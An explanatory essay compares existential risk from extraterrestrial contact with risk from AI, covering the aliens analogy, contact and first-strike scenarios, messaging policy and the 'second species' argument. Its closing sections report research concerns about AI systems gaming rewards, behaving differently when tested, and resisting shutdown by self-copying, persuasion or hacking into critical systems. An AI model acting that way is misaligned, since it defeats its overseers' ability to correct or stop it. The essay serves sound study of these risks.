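# Existential risk from extraterrestrial intelligence and from artificial intelligence compared

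## What is being compared, and what would make the two dangers differ in kind?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of what the future could have held. Asteroid impacts and engineered pandemics are familiar examples. Humanity might also encounter an extraterrestrial intelligence (ETI), or build an artificial intelligence (AI), that destroys or displaces it.

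Since at least 2014, scientists worried about AI have used the danger from aliens to explain the danger from AI. They point out that nobody would ignore news from astronomers that a stronger civilization was on its way, yet most people ignore the laboratories building something comparable. Others think the two dangers differ in kind, because people would unite against invaders, whereas an AI would emerge among the people who made it and surpass them. The disagreement is partly about politics and technology and partly about what it means for two dangers to differ in kind, so the terms need careful definition.

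### Terms

People could survive the arrival of a stronger mind but permanently lose control of every important decision about their future, which the second half of the definition of existential risk covers. The historian Yuval Noah Harari seems to have meant this when he warned in 2023 of "the end of the period dominated by human beings" (Taylor, 2023, *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat*). Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, talks more about extinction. He puts the chance that AI causes it within 30 years at 10% to 20% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*). Philosophers also disagree about whether some futures, such as one full of flourishing non-human minds, would count as losses.

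An ETI is any intelligence that originated away from Earth, and it need not be biological. In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Wim Naudé (2023) describes the existential threat from alien machines as a neglected possibility. The comparison between ETI and AI therefore distinguishes minds by where they originated, whatever they are made of. Nobody has confirmed that any ETI exists. *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, a paper that classifies the ways ETI could endanger humanity, puts "alien invasion" among the minuscule risks. AI researchers who talk about aliens use them as a thought experiment, and their argument does not depend on aliens existing.

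A superintelligence is an intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every task that matters for power. These are the tasks by which one group comes to dominate another, such as inventing technology, planning, fighting and persuading people. Chess and Go are not among them, although Hinton expects that no human will ever again beat machines at either. To illustrate persuasion, Hinton told the British broadcaster LBC that a promise of free candy for a week would be enough to get a group of three-year-olds to hand over power (Heren, *'Godfather of AI' warns 'alien superintelligence' could replace humans*). No AI system is superintelligent yet. In November 2026 Hinton thought that the field was close to an intermediate stage, in which AI systems develop their own next versions without human help (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).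 The definition does not depend on where the intelligence came from, and a civilization able to travel between stars would very probably meet it.

A misaligned AI is one whose goals or conduct depart from what its makers or humanity would want, and it need not be malicious. Hinton said that the main concern of present systems "is to achieve whatever goal you give them", rather than human well-being (Ma, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, 2026). Problems can then arise from the subgoals a system adopts along the way. Hinton's example of a subgoal is getting to an airport in order to travel from Switzerland to North America (interview in Digital Watch, *Are we creating alien beings?*, 2025). Gaining power and staying switched on are useful subgoals for almost any goal, so a capable system might pursue both without being asked to.

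"Misaligned" has no exact counterpart for ETI. An alien mind could have aims that clash badly with human ones, but nobody built it to serve humans, so it has not departed from such a purpose. The vocabulary of AI safety thus contains an implicit reference to makers, and it is worth checking whether the arguments that use it depend on that reference.

### The argument from arrival

Some people have feared both dangers for similar reasons. Stephen Hawking warned in 2010, based on human history, that a more advanced alien civilization would probably destroy humanity, and in 2014 that full AI could end the human race. The astrophysicist Mario Livio (2015) compared the two warnings in *Intelligent Machines* and observed that, if taken seriously, they might be reasons to avoid both looking for advanced aliens and trying to build superior machines.

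Hawking also helped present an early version of the now-standard comparison. In May 2014 he signed an article in The Independent, *Stephen Hawking*, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The four asked readers to imagine that a superior alien civilization had sent the message "We'll arrive in a few decades". They doubted that humanity would merely ask the aliens to call on arrival and promise to "leave the lights on", but said it was treating AI in roughly this way. Hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes, they wrote, was seriously studying AI's risks.

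Russell reworked the joke in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In this version, the aliens send an email, which TIME quotes as "Be warned: we shall arrive in 30–50 years." Humanity sends an automatic reply that it is "currently out of office" and will respond when it gets back.

Harari gave a version with a shorter deadline in a talk at the CogX Festival in London on 12 September 2023. He asked the audience to suppose that an alien species would arrive in five years. The aliens might be pleasant and might even "cure cancer", but they would take control of the world away from humans, and people would be terrified. He said humanity is already in this situation, except that the threat is coming from California "instead of coming from outer space".

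Hinton has repeatedly compared AI to aliens. In May 2023, as he left Google, he said it was "like aliens have landed on our planet" and that people had not quite noticed because the aliens spoke such good English (Lazarus 2023, *The godfather of AI*). The Keen On America podcast's page for its 2025 interview with him, *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton warns that We're Creating 'Alien Beings'*, paraphrases him as arguing that people should be as concerned as if they had spotted an alien invasion fleet through a telescope. By October 2026 he had dropped the simile, telling the Guardian that "now we're creating alien beings" and that humanity had only "a couple of years" to adapt. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin 2026) discusses that remark.

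Without the jokes and the deadlines, Russell, Harari and Hinton share an argument:

1. If people learned that a far more capable alien intelligence would reach Earth within a few decades, they would be alarmed, and rightly.
2. The development of superintelligent AI resembles such an arrival in the respects that make the alarm right.
3. So people should be alarmed by the development of superintelligent AI.

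The words "and rightly" are an addition to Harari's prediction, which was only that people would be terrified. People fear many harmless things, so a conclusion about how they should react has to start from alarm that the facts would justify.

Most of the dispute is about how closely AI resembles an alien arrival. In every version of the analogy the aliens are more capable than humans, and in most there is still time to prepare. The versions differ on what the aliens intend. Russell's announce a visit but give no purpose. Harari's might end up in charge even if they are benevolent. Hinton's are invaders, which makes the comparison harder to defend, because an AI resembles an invader only if it is misaligned or someone hostile directs it. To resemble Harari's visitors, it would only have to end up in charge. The 2014 article makes a related distinction between the short term, when AI's effects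 depend on who controls it, and the long term, when they depend on whether anyone can.

The two dangers also differ in certainty. Once the aliens have sent their message, everyone knows they are coming, but nobody has a comparable message about superintelligence, let alone a hostile one. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong and that his extinction figure was "not grounded on science". Hinton answered, in the exchange that Constantin recounts, that nobody would board a bus after hearing that it had a 10% chance of crashing. He seems right that alarm does not require certainty, but his analogy takes the 10% as given, and Huang was objecting to where Hinton's number comes from. Hinton had conceded that point a year earlier, when he told his interviewer that such numbers "are all just gut feelings".

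The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects the resemblance more thoroughly, arguing that language models are "interactive fiction" and not beings of any sort. Others doubt that a mind formed from human writing can be alien. The argument from arrival depends on the narrower questions of whether such a system could take control and whether anyone could stop it.

### The thesis that the dangers differ

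The opposing thesis makes two claims. The first, the cooperation claim, is that people would work together against an outside rival in a way that they would not against AI. An outside rival here is a powerful agent that humans did not make and that reaches them from elsewhere. The second, the successor claim, is that a created successor, a mind that humans made and that comes to surpass or replace them, is a different sort of threat from any outsider, however strong.

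A person can hold either claim without the other. Someone might expect humanity to unite against both dangers, or neither, and still think being overtaken by our own creation is different from being conquered by strangers. Someone else might think the loss would be the same in both cases and only the politics would differ.

This thesis partly agrees with the argument from arrival. Russell's joke depends on the listener agreeing that humanity would respond to the aliens and has not responded to AI. He and a defender of the cooperation claim therefore both start from the observation that people respond to the two dangers differently, but they disagree about why. Russell treats the difference as an oversight that people could correct by thinking the matter through. The defender thinks it follows from where each danger comes from. People are building, selling and using AI, and on this view thinking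 about it more will not turn it into an outside enemy.

Hinton sides with Russell on this. In the abstract for his MIT talk *Living with Alien Beings*, he said he would speculate on why the public is not more scared of an AI takeover, and he singled out the idea that language models are "just stochastic parrots", systems that string words together with no understanding. If that idea explains the lack of fear, then origin has little to do with it, because people would be equally calm about extraterrestrials they believed had no understanding.

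Hinton has also given a reason to doubt the cooperation claim. In a lecture of January 2026, which Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026) summarizes, he granted that governments will not collaborate over cyberattacks or autonomous weapons, because they use these against each other. He thinks preventing an AI takeover is different because the Chinese Communist Party and Donald Trump both want to stay in charge, so a country that found out how to keep AI from wanting control would tell its rivals at once. If he is right, a created successor could unite people much as an outside rival might. His argument rests on shared interests, though, and governments do not always manage to act on those.

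### Matched cases

The two dangers differ in kind if some difference between them would remain even if their power, probability, timing and goals were equal, so that origin alone explained it. Many real differences do not meet this condition. If a catastrophe caused by AI were a thousand times more likely than an alien invasion, AI would be the more urgent danger and there would be an excellent reason to spend more on AI safety than on planetary defence, but this would not be evidence of a difference in kind.

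To look for such a difference, we can build matched cases, which are imagined cases alike in everything but one feature. Moral philosophers use them to ask, for example, whether killing is worse than letting die. They describe two people with the same motive and the same victim, one of whom kills the victim while the other watches the victim die, and ask whether the second behaved any better. If the verdict differs between the cases, the feature that changed must be part of the reason.

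Two hypothetical cases differ only in where a superintelligence comes from. In the first, a probe from another star is carrying it to Earth. Twenty years from now, unless somebody prevents it, the superintelligence will have a 10% chance of seizing the world's factories, power grids and armies, which it would run for a project in which humans have no part. In the second, a laboratory in California is building the superintelligence, and the timing, the odds, its abilities and its project are the same. Is the danger different? Would people respond differently? If things went badly, would they have lost something different, or something worse?

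The 10% has to be the chance before anyone responds. If people united against the probe and quarrelled over the laboratory, the final odds would differ. That difference would be a result of the comparison, so including it in the initial description would beg the question.

A harder problem is that origin seldom varies by itself. The laboratory has investors who profit if it finishes early and engineers who could walk out, and the probe has neither, so the two cases differ in incentives as well as origin. To match them, we can suppose that companies on Earth earn fortunes by guiding the probe in, and that every government fears a rival will befriend the visitor first. If people then dither over the probe as they do over the laboratory, incentives rather than origin explained the difference in response. If they still rally against the probe, origin remains a possible explanation.

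A defender of the thesis can fairly object that this is too strict. Created minds nearly always have makers who stand to gain from them, and invaders almost never do, so origin matters a great deal, even if it does so through incentives. The objection is sound in practice, but it is still useful to know whether origin itself or incentives make the two dangers differ, because laws and treaties can change incentives but not a mind's origin.

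Imagined cases are also more useful for some of these questions than for others. How people would respond is a factual question, and intuitions about a fictional probe are weak evidence compared with the record of how groups have behaved under threat. A well-built pair of cases may be about the best evidence available on what people would have lost, since that is largely a matter of judgement.

Four features tend to vary with a mind's origin, and each needs to be separated from it. The first is incentives, meaning who gains from bringing the mind about and who gains from abandoning a common defence. The second is timing, which covers both the length of the warning and whether the danger arrives suddenly or gradually. (The aliens in the examples above range from fifty years away to already landed.) The third is values. A mind trained on human writing might share more of people's aims than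 a mind from another star, or might only appear to. The fourth is the moral relation between the parties. Makers may bear a responsibility for what they make, and may have duties to it or claims on it, that strangers do not have towards each other. This feature is the hardest to equalize, because having made something is itself a fact about its origin.

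## How could contact with extraterrestrials destroy humanity, and how likely is that?

Stephen Hawking warned about aliens by comparing a visit from them to Columbus's landing in America, "which didn't turn out well for the Native Americans" (quoted in Broadview). Contact could be dangerous in many ways, and some of the people who have studied them think conquest, the danger most people picture, is one of the least likely.

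Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) give the broadest list of contact scenarios in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* They define contact as anything an extraterrestrial intelligence does that affects humans, including sending a radio signal that someone happens to pick up. They sort the outcomes by whether humans would gain, lose or hardly care. They devote much of the list to harmful scenarios but warn that this doesn't mean harm is likely, and they assign no probabilities.

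Most of the harmful scenarios assume that the extraterrestrials are stronger than humans. Humans have had radio for about a century, a tiny fraction of the Earth's age, so a civilization that began at a random time in the past few billion years is very unlikely to be at the same stage. Less advanced civilizations cannot make contact, so any that does is probably far ahead of ours. Baum and colleagues conclude that humans would almost certainly lose a fight and might well not survive the defeat.

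### From attack to accident

The geographer Jared Diamond, whom Baum and colleagues quote, thought that aliens might treat humans as humans have treated unfamiliar peoples and apes, which would include killing, infecting and enslaving them. The astronomer Martin Ryle opposed signalling to aliens because he feared an attack. Greed is a poor motive for an attack, but ideology and fear are harder to rule out. Organic molecules from Earth may be useless to aliens as food, and a society that can travel between stars has presumably found easier ways to feed itself and get work done. Korhonen (2013) adds in *MAD with aliens?* that such travellers would have to recycle almost everything on board, and that they could get raw materials more easily from asteroids and gas giants than from an inhabited planet.

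Goodwill would not guarantee safety either. Baum and colleagues distinguish selfish civilizations, which care only about themselves, from universalist ones, which value the same things wherever they occur. A universalist civilization that wanted as many lives as possible might calculate that Earth's resources could support more lives without humans. Or it might notice carbon dioxide building up in Earth's atmosphere, conclude that humans expand destructively, and stop them before they threatened anyone else. Baum and colleagues offer this as a reason to cut greenhouse gas emissions, though they grant that there may be much stronger reasons.

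Aliens could also destroy humanity as a side effect. Humans have driven species extinct without disliking them and sometimes without knowing they existed. A civilization that expanded as fast as it sustainably could would probably consume whatever it found here, and would destroy humans if they got in the way. An alien physics experiment might accidentally make part of the galaxy uninhabitable, or an alien AI might escape its makers' control.

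Self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from local material, would make expansion between stars much easier. If every probe makes one copy per round, a single probe becomes more than 130 billion after 37 rounds, roughly one for each star in the Milky Way. Travel takes most of the time, but a civilization could still colonize or at least explore the galaxy in under 100 million years, less than 1% of the galaxy's age, according to an estimate cited in *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (de Magalhães, 2015). *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) considers visitors much more likely to be small machines than living crews, because bodies are heavy and fragile.

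They worry especially about a wave of probes travelling at nearly the speed of light, because the light that could reveal it would arrive only a little ahead of the probes. The warning time grows with distance. If the wave set out from a million light years away at 99% of light speed, astronomers would have about 10,000 years to notice it, provided they recognized what they were seeing. Probes already here would give less warning. Science fiction writers call them berserkers, machines that lie dormant until a young species crosses some threshold and then attack. Turchin and Denkenberger cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong, who judged this unlikely because humans still exist and nobody sees probes fighting each other elsewhere. The first reason is weak, because if we had already crossed the threshold, nobody would be here to discuss it. Human survival therefore shows at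 most that we have not crossed it yet.

Extraterrestrials could also destroy humanity unintentionally, through contamination. On Earth, a disease that spreads easily and kills nearly everyone soon runs out of hosts, so such diseases are rare. A microbe that evolved elsewhere would not have faced that limit here, and human immune systems would never have encountered it. However, its separate evolution may also protect us, because pathogens depend on their hosts' biology and an alien one might be unable to use anything in a human body. It could still attack crops or livestock, or spread as an invasive species. Turchin and Denkenberger doubt that contamination will happen, mainly because they expect probes rather than large ships full of organisms. Baum and colleagues worry that extraterrestrials could use knowledge of our biology to harm us deliberately, so they advise against describing it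 in messages. Past messages have included such information, including the structure of DNA.

Extraterrestrials might disrupt human society without visiting. Baum and colleagues note that stone-age cultures have usually collapsed after meeting modern societies, and they suggest that alien technology and beliefs could demoralize humans in the same way. These precedents are less alarming than they look, because those cultures also lost people to disease and land to settlers, and a radio signal would not bring disease or settlers. The demoralization would also have to be permanent to count as an existential loss. A signal could do more direct harm if it contained a hostile program or instructions for building something dangerous.

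### Why strangers might strike first

Any spacecraft fast enough for travel between stars could also be used as a weapon. Korhonen calculates that each tonne of a craft moving at a tenth of light speed carries as much energy as 0.107 gigatons of TNT, about twice the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever exploded. At 99% of light speed, the figure is 131 gigatons, some 20 times the world's nuclear stockpile. Sensors like those of the Hubble Space Telescope might detect a large probe coming at 12% of light speed only 12 to 24 hours before it hit, so a civilization that waits for evidence of an attack may have too little time to respond.

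Exchanging messages with an extraterrestrial civilization may not reveal its intentions. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, start from the view, influential in the philosophy of language, that words get their meaning from how people use them in a context. Someone who arrives among speakers of an unknown language can learn it by pointing, trying out words and watching the reactions. Two civilizations that exchange signals across light years share no such context and wait decades or centuries for each answer, so on this view they could never establish what "we come in peace" means. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis think this would put them in a Hobbesian trap, in which each side attacks because it fears the other will.

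To see how the trap works, suppose a civilization values peaceful coexistence at 100, surviving alone after destroying its neighbour at 90, and its own destruction at 0. If it thinks the neighbour will strike with probability *p*, waiting has an expected value of 100 × (1 − *p*), while striking at once guarantees 90. Striking is therefore better whenever *p* is above 10%. The neighbour can make the same calculation, and each knows that the other can, so both have a reason to raise their estimate of *p*. Game theorists call striking the risk-dominant choice because it is the safer bet for a player who is sufficiently unsure of the other, even if neither side is malicious and both prefer peace. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis conclude that contact is an underestimated existential risk, and that even information about where an ETI lives would be dangerous to spread.

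The "dark forest" hypothesis extends this reasoning to the whole galaxy. It holds that civilizations keep silent because any that reveals itself risks destruction by the others, which would explain why astronomers have heard from none. The name comes from Liu Cixin's 2008 novel *The Dark Forest*, but the encyclopedia article *Dark forest hypothesis* notes that an earlier novel, *The Forge of God*, compared humanity to an infant crying in the woods and "drawing down the wolves". The civilizations in Liu's novel want above all to survive. Lane's *Self-Preservation and Information* defends a similar premise, arguing that self-preservation and acquiring resources would serve an alien civilization whatever its ultimate goals. People worry about the subgoals of AI for the same reason. However, a civilization that wants to survive does not necessarily benefit from attacking others.

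Korhonen argues that striking first is usually a bad choice. He points out that some American planners argued for preventive war against the Soviet Union in the early 1950s because they thought war was coming anyway and would be worse if delayed. They lost the argument, partly because no first strike could reliably prevent retaliation. An interstellar attacker would face the same difficulty, and its information would be out of date. If a million civilizations were spread evenly through the galaxy, the average distance between them would be about 200 light years. An attacker would see its target as it was 200 years earlier, and its weapons would take at least another 200 years to arrive. With 100,000 civilizations, the total delay approaches 900 years. A target that had just invented radio when the attacker observed it might have colonies and weapons of its own by the time the attacker's weapons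 arrived.

Killing almost everyone would not be enough, because survivors could rebuild and take revenge. Korhonen says that 5,000 people, growing at 1% a year, could repopulate the Earth to seven billion in a little over 700 years. In fact it would take about 1,400 years at that rate, and 700 only at 2%, but either is short by the standards of the galaxy. Other civilizations might also witness the attack and decide to eliminate the attacker before it turned on them. To escape punishment, then, an attacker has to identify every important target, hit them all, destroy the victim's ability to retaliate and have no dangerous witnesses. Korhonen multiplies the four probabilities and subtracts the result from one:

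chance of punishment = 1 − (identified × hit × destroyed × no witnesses)

An attacker that is 95% sure of each has an 18.5% chance of being punished, and one that is 90% sure has a 34% chance. These figures are somewhat too high because they count every failure as leading to retaliation, when survivors might be unable to retaliate or might prefer to hide. The risk is still far from negligible when the punishment could be the loss of a planet.

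Korhonen's lower figure gives an attacker an 18.5% chance of being destroyed in return. In the example above, this reduces the value of striking from 90 to about 73, so striking is the better choice only if the attacker thinks the neighbour is more than 27% likely to strike. Deterrence therefore reduces the risk of a first strike but does not eliminate it. Korhonen admits that deterrence may fail completely against aliens who consider exterminating others a sacred duty, or who are advanced enough to be invulnerable. He expects invulnerable aliens to have little reason to attack, since humans could never threaten them. He considers the most dangerous neighbour to be a moderately advanced one, confined to one planetary system, that could send a weapon but not survive one.

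Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, tested this logic by simulating a stronger civilization and a weaker one that might overtake it. When neither cared about the other's survival, the stronger always attacked. When both considered attacking a tenth as bad as being destroyed, and each knew that the other felt the same, a stronger civilization that modelled its neighbour as rational never attacked. When each side instead thought the other was as likely to be selfish as not, attacks occurred in up to about 23% of cases, but the margin of error is nearly 25 percentage points, so this result is suggestive at best. The simulation also assumes that the civilizations know each other's locations and that attacks are instantaneous and completely destroy a weaker target. These assumptions remove the delays and survivors on which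 Korhonen's argument depends, so the simulation cannot refute it.

*Saved by the Dark Forest* (Jebari and Asker, 2024), a reply to Jebari's own earlier paper, argues that if humans found an ETI nearby, they should infer that many more exist undetected. If the neighbours in such a crowded galaxy are still alive, something may be preventing attacks, and if both parties reason this way, neither expects the other to strike. The inference is reasonable, but a believer in the dark forest could answer that the neighbours are alive because they hid.

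### How likely an arrival is

Turchin and Denkenberger organize the risks by possible answers to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of aliens, although they have had ample time to cross the galaxy. The first possible answer is that no civilization exists close enough for its light to have reached us. In that case no alien threatens humanity, but the silence might be evidence of a Great Filter, a step or catastrophe that keeps most matter from giving rise to visible, space-faring civilizations. The second is that aliens are already here but hidden. The third is that they exist but have not arrived, in which case we can at least estimate the chance that they will arrive soon.

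For a traditional invasion by living aliens, Turchin and Denkenberger assume that the arrival is about equally likely at any time in Earth's history. If one arrival falls somewhere within four billion years, the chance that it falls in a given century is

100 ÷ 4,000,000,000 = 1 in 40 million.

This estimate assumes that extraterrestrials arrive. If the chance of that is only 1%, the estimate drops to 1 in 4 billion.

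Their other example concerns a wave of self-replicating probes that has not reached Earth yet. The typical distance between civilizations is a billion light years, the wave travels at half the speed of light, and humans remain vulnerable for another thousand years, until they can use the whole energy output of a star. At that speed the wave needs two billion years to cross the gap, so the chance that it arrives during the vulnerable period is

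1,000 ÷ 2,000,000,000 = 5 in 10 million.

Turchin and Denkenberger give 2 in a million, which is four times as high, and none of their stated assumptions explains the difference. Their figure would be right if the wave had only a quarter of the distance left to cover, but they do not say that it has. They probably multiplied the billion by the speed instead of dividing, since 1,000 ÷ (1,000,000,000 × 0.5) is 2 in a million. Multiplying is wrong because it would make a slow wave more likely to arrive in time than a fast one. The corrected figure is 1 in 20 million per century, close to the one for invasion, because each is a short period divided by a few billion years.

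A more serious worry is that Earth's quiet past might mislead us, since planets where aliens destroyed everyone have no observers left. Turchin and Denkenberger borrow an answer from work by Nick Bostrom and colleagues on natural catastrophes. Many stars are much older than the Sun. If sterilizing events were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before such events reached them, and Earth's late formation would be surprising. On this reasoning, such events probably happen no more than once in a billion years, which gives a risk of at most 1 in 10 million per century.

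For the danger to reach even 1 in 1,000 per century, aliens would have to arrive about every 100,000 years, and life on Earth would have survived some 40,000 visits. Visitors who come at random are therefore very unlikely to destroy humanity this century, even if the inputs are wrong by a large factor. The arithmetic shows much less about visitors who come because of something humans did. If aliens set out after noticing our radio signals, they would arrive in the centuries just after we began transmitting, and life's survival over the past four billion years is no evidence about that risk.

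We also cannot calculate the probability that extraterrestrial intelligence exists. The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) began in 1960, when the astronomer Frank Drake pointed a radio telescope at two nearby stars for about 140 hours, as Douglas Vakoch, founder of the messaging group METI International, told Yascha Mounk. Searchers have found nothing, but they have covered very little. Centauri Dreams' *Exploring the Contact Paradox* (2020) gives the example of a galaxy with 10,000 technological species, where astronomers would have to search 10 to 20 million stars to find one. A survey of a million stars, the scale of the Breakthrough Listen project, would then have at best a 5% to 10% chance of success, and less if the species were not transmitting at the time. The lack of detections is decent evidence against civilizations that spread everywhere and rebuild what they find,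 but it is only weak evidence against quiet ones.

Jacob Haqq-Misra, one of Baum's co-authors, argued on The Planetary Society's *Space Policy Edition* (2023) that nobody can know in advance whether contact would be good or bad. He seems right that nobody can know what aliens would want. Estimating how often they might arrive does not require knowing their intentions, but estimating the total risk does, and there are no data on those intentions.

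### The dispute over sending messages

*A Brief-ish History of METI. Part I* (Williams, 2026) reports that people have tried to contact aliens for about as long as they have listened for them. Messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI) means deliberately sending signals to aliens. The best-known attempt is the Arecibo message of 1974, which astronomers aimed at a star cluster thousands of light years away, more as a demonstration than in hope of an answer. Other messages have followed, and some scientists strongly object to sending them. Diamond called astronomers who wanted to send more signals "naïve, even dangerous".

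De Magalhães defends messaging by arguing that any aliens able to reach the solar system probably know about us already. Oxygen and methane in Earth's atmosphere have been detectable signs of life for more than two billion years. If such aliens exist and have left Earth alone, an invitation should not provoke them, and they might help humanity survive its own technology. He proposes broadcasting the invitation on ordinary radio and television, which already leak into space, so it would reveal nothing new. This makes his proposal easier to defend than aiming a powerful beam at a particular star.

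The disagreement depends largely on whether any civilization is able to harm humans but unaware of them. Estimates of how far away aliens could detect Earth's broadcasts range from about 25 to 100 light years, and by one analysis that de Magalhães cites, listeners in other star systems would need extremely large antennas to detect them at all. A directed message could therefore alert listeners with modest equipment who would otherwise miss humanity. Earth's atmosphere also reveals life but not necessarily technology, and aliens who ignored microbes for two billion years might react differently to a technological species. De Magalhães's argument works well for very advanced observers, but less well for the fearful, moderately advanced neighbour that Korhonen describes.

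Korhonen is cautiously optimistic about METI. He thinks the threat of retaliation would deter a neighbour from attacking, as would the possibility that a message from an apparently weak civilization might be bait. He is more worried about human starships, which another species could mistake for weapons. Turchin and Denkenberger consider METI less risky than passive listening, because a telescope can pick up a dangerous message from perhaps a billion light years away. They expect human signals to reach only the nearest few hundred light years before humans have a superintelligent AI to defend them. If somebody 100 light years away receives a message sent in 2026, Earth cannot get a response before 2226. Baum and colleagues take a middle position and would limit first messages to simple mathematics.

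Opponents can reasonably reply that a few enthusiasts should not take a small risk on everyone's behalf. The existing rules do not settle who should decide. Under the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1 June 2026), researchers who think they have detected an ETI should check the evidence with independent teams and, once they have confirmed it, tell the public, other scientists and the Secretary-General of the United Nations. They should not reply until the UN and other representative bodies have held consultations. A footnote excludes messages sent before any detection, so the declaration does not restrict them.

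The wording on replies took some negotiation. In *SETI Post-Detection Protocols*, Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025) recount that the Academy's SETI committee adopted its first declaration in 1989, drafted a supplement on sending communications in 1995, took both to a UN committee in 2000 and shortened the declaration in 2010. During the latest revision, the clause on replies went from a stronger version tried in 2024, to a weaker alternative offered in August 2025, to a plain statement in the September draft that nobody should reply while consultations were under way. The International Academy of Astronautics (2026) announced that more than 350 researchers and practitioners took part in the process. Garrett and colleagues report that they invited over 350 people to comment on the August draft and that 30 responded.

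The declaration is voluntary, and institutions do not sign it. It leaves the procedure for consultations to a separate agreement. It covers discoveries but contains no plan for defence, although its definition of alien technology includes physical artefacts. The astrophysicist Avi Loeb encountered this gap after astronomers spotted 3I/ATLAS, an object from outside the solar system, in 2025. Most observers thought it was probably a comet, but Loeb suggested that it might be alien technology and possibly hostile. He told Taylor (2026), in *'We're not prepared!'*, that he had asked the United Nations to help set up a committee on how to respond to interstellar objects. UN officials suggested that he try the International Astronomical Union.

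## How could AI made by humans destroy humanity, and how do its odds and timing compare?

Companies are already trying to build superintelligence, and outsiders can use and test much of what they make, whereas nobody knows whether any extraterrestrials exist. The usual argument that this work could end in disaster rests on the assumptions that people will build an AI better than themselves at gaining power and that it will pursue aims they did not intend. The argument does not depend on the AI hating anyone.

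### The second species argument

Humans control the Earth because their intelligence lets them run complex societies and invent technology. If AI became better at both and did not want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on the planet. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, calls this the "second species" argument and breaks it into four claims. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people can.)

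1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with what humans want.
4. They will gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo sees a significant chance of this unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it.

Stuart Russell calls the same worry the gorilla problem. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* quotes him asking "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" alongside much more intelligent machines. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival now depends largely on what people decide. Campanella (2024) adds that the ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the human lineage by pure chance. Unlike those apes, AI developers can choose what to build and how to train it.

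AI Impacts, a research group, lists several objections. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not dominate them, and a calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic but controls nothing. These examples show that "intelligence" is too vague a word, but the argument still holds if "intelligence" means only the abilities that bring power. Another objection is that humans dominate other animals because they store knowledge in their culture and pass it on, not because individuals are so clever. That may well be true, but it is not very reassuring, because an AI can copy itself and could share what it learns with every copy.

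All four of Ngo's claims have to be true for the argument to work, so even moderate doubts about each make the combined probability much lower. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give all four together a 41% chance. At 50% each, the combined chance is about 6%, and at 30% it is below 1%. In the conclusion to *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo is most confident that people will build superintelligent AI and least confident that it will pursue large-scale goals of its own. He thinks reasonable people could dispute any of the four claims.

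### From capability to control

Nothing obvious would stop AI at the human level. *The Problem* (2024), a position paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that Go programs took about a year to go from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and engineers can add hardware much more easily than evolution could enlarge a head that has to fit through a birth canal. But Go has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, unlike most routes to power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites sceptics who note that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production.

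The claim about goals has become easier to believe since Ngo wrote, because companies now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, expects this to continue, since trading systems, military robots and personal assistants all work better with more autonomy, and the market rewards autonomy more than safety. Still, the second species argument depends on AI having goals that span something like a century, and an agent that spends a day finishing a software project does not necessarily have such goals.

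An AI's goals might be wrong because developers train it partly by rewarding behaviour they like, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Even when the behaviour is right, many different goals could have produced it, and the developer cannot easily tell which one the system has learned. Rendall and colleagues add that leading models can often recognize when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently. A system with the wrong goals could destroy people as a side effect, much as an expanding alien civilization might. Hawking's example was a hydroelectric project that floods a valley with an anthill in it.

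Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, think this worry ignores the record. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they argue that developers should be much better than evolution at producing the motives they want, because training can adjust every parameter of a neural network, whereas evolution could shape minds only through genes. They also point out that OpenAI's language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, watched what went wrong and fixed it. This is good evidence about systems that people can still correct, but weaker evidence about a system that can resist correction or hide its faults.

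Almost any goal would give an AI a reason to stay switched on. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence could copy itself across the internet, persuade people to leave it running, or break into critical systems to gain bargaining power. Before an AI became that powerful, it and its makers might fall into the same Hobbesian trap as two wary civilizations.

Humans could also lose control gradually. Nielsen compares powerful AI to Facebook and X, which would be hard to switch off even if people decided they were harmful, because so much depends on them and powerful interests want to keep them. People have already delegated some dangerous decisions to machines. Trading algorithms contributed to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which markets lost over a trillion dollars in 36 minutes. The Soviet Union built a system to launch its nuclear weapons automatically if its leaders were dead.

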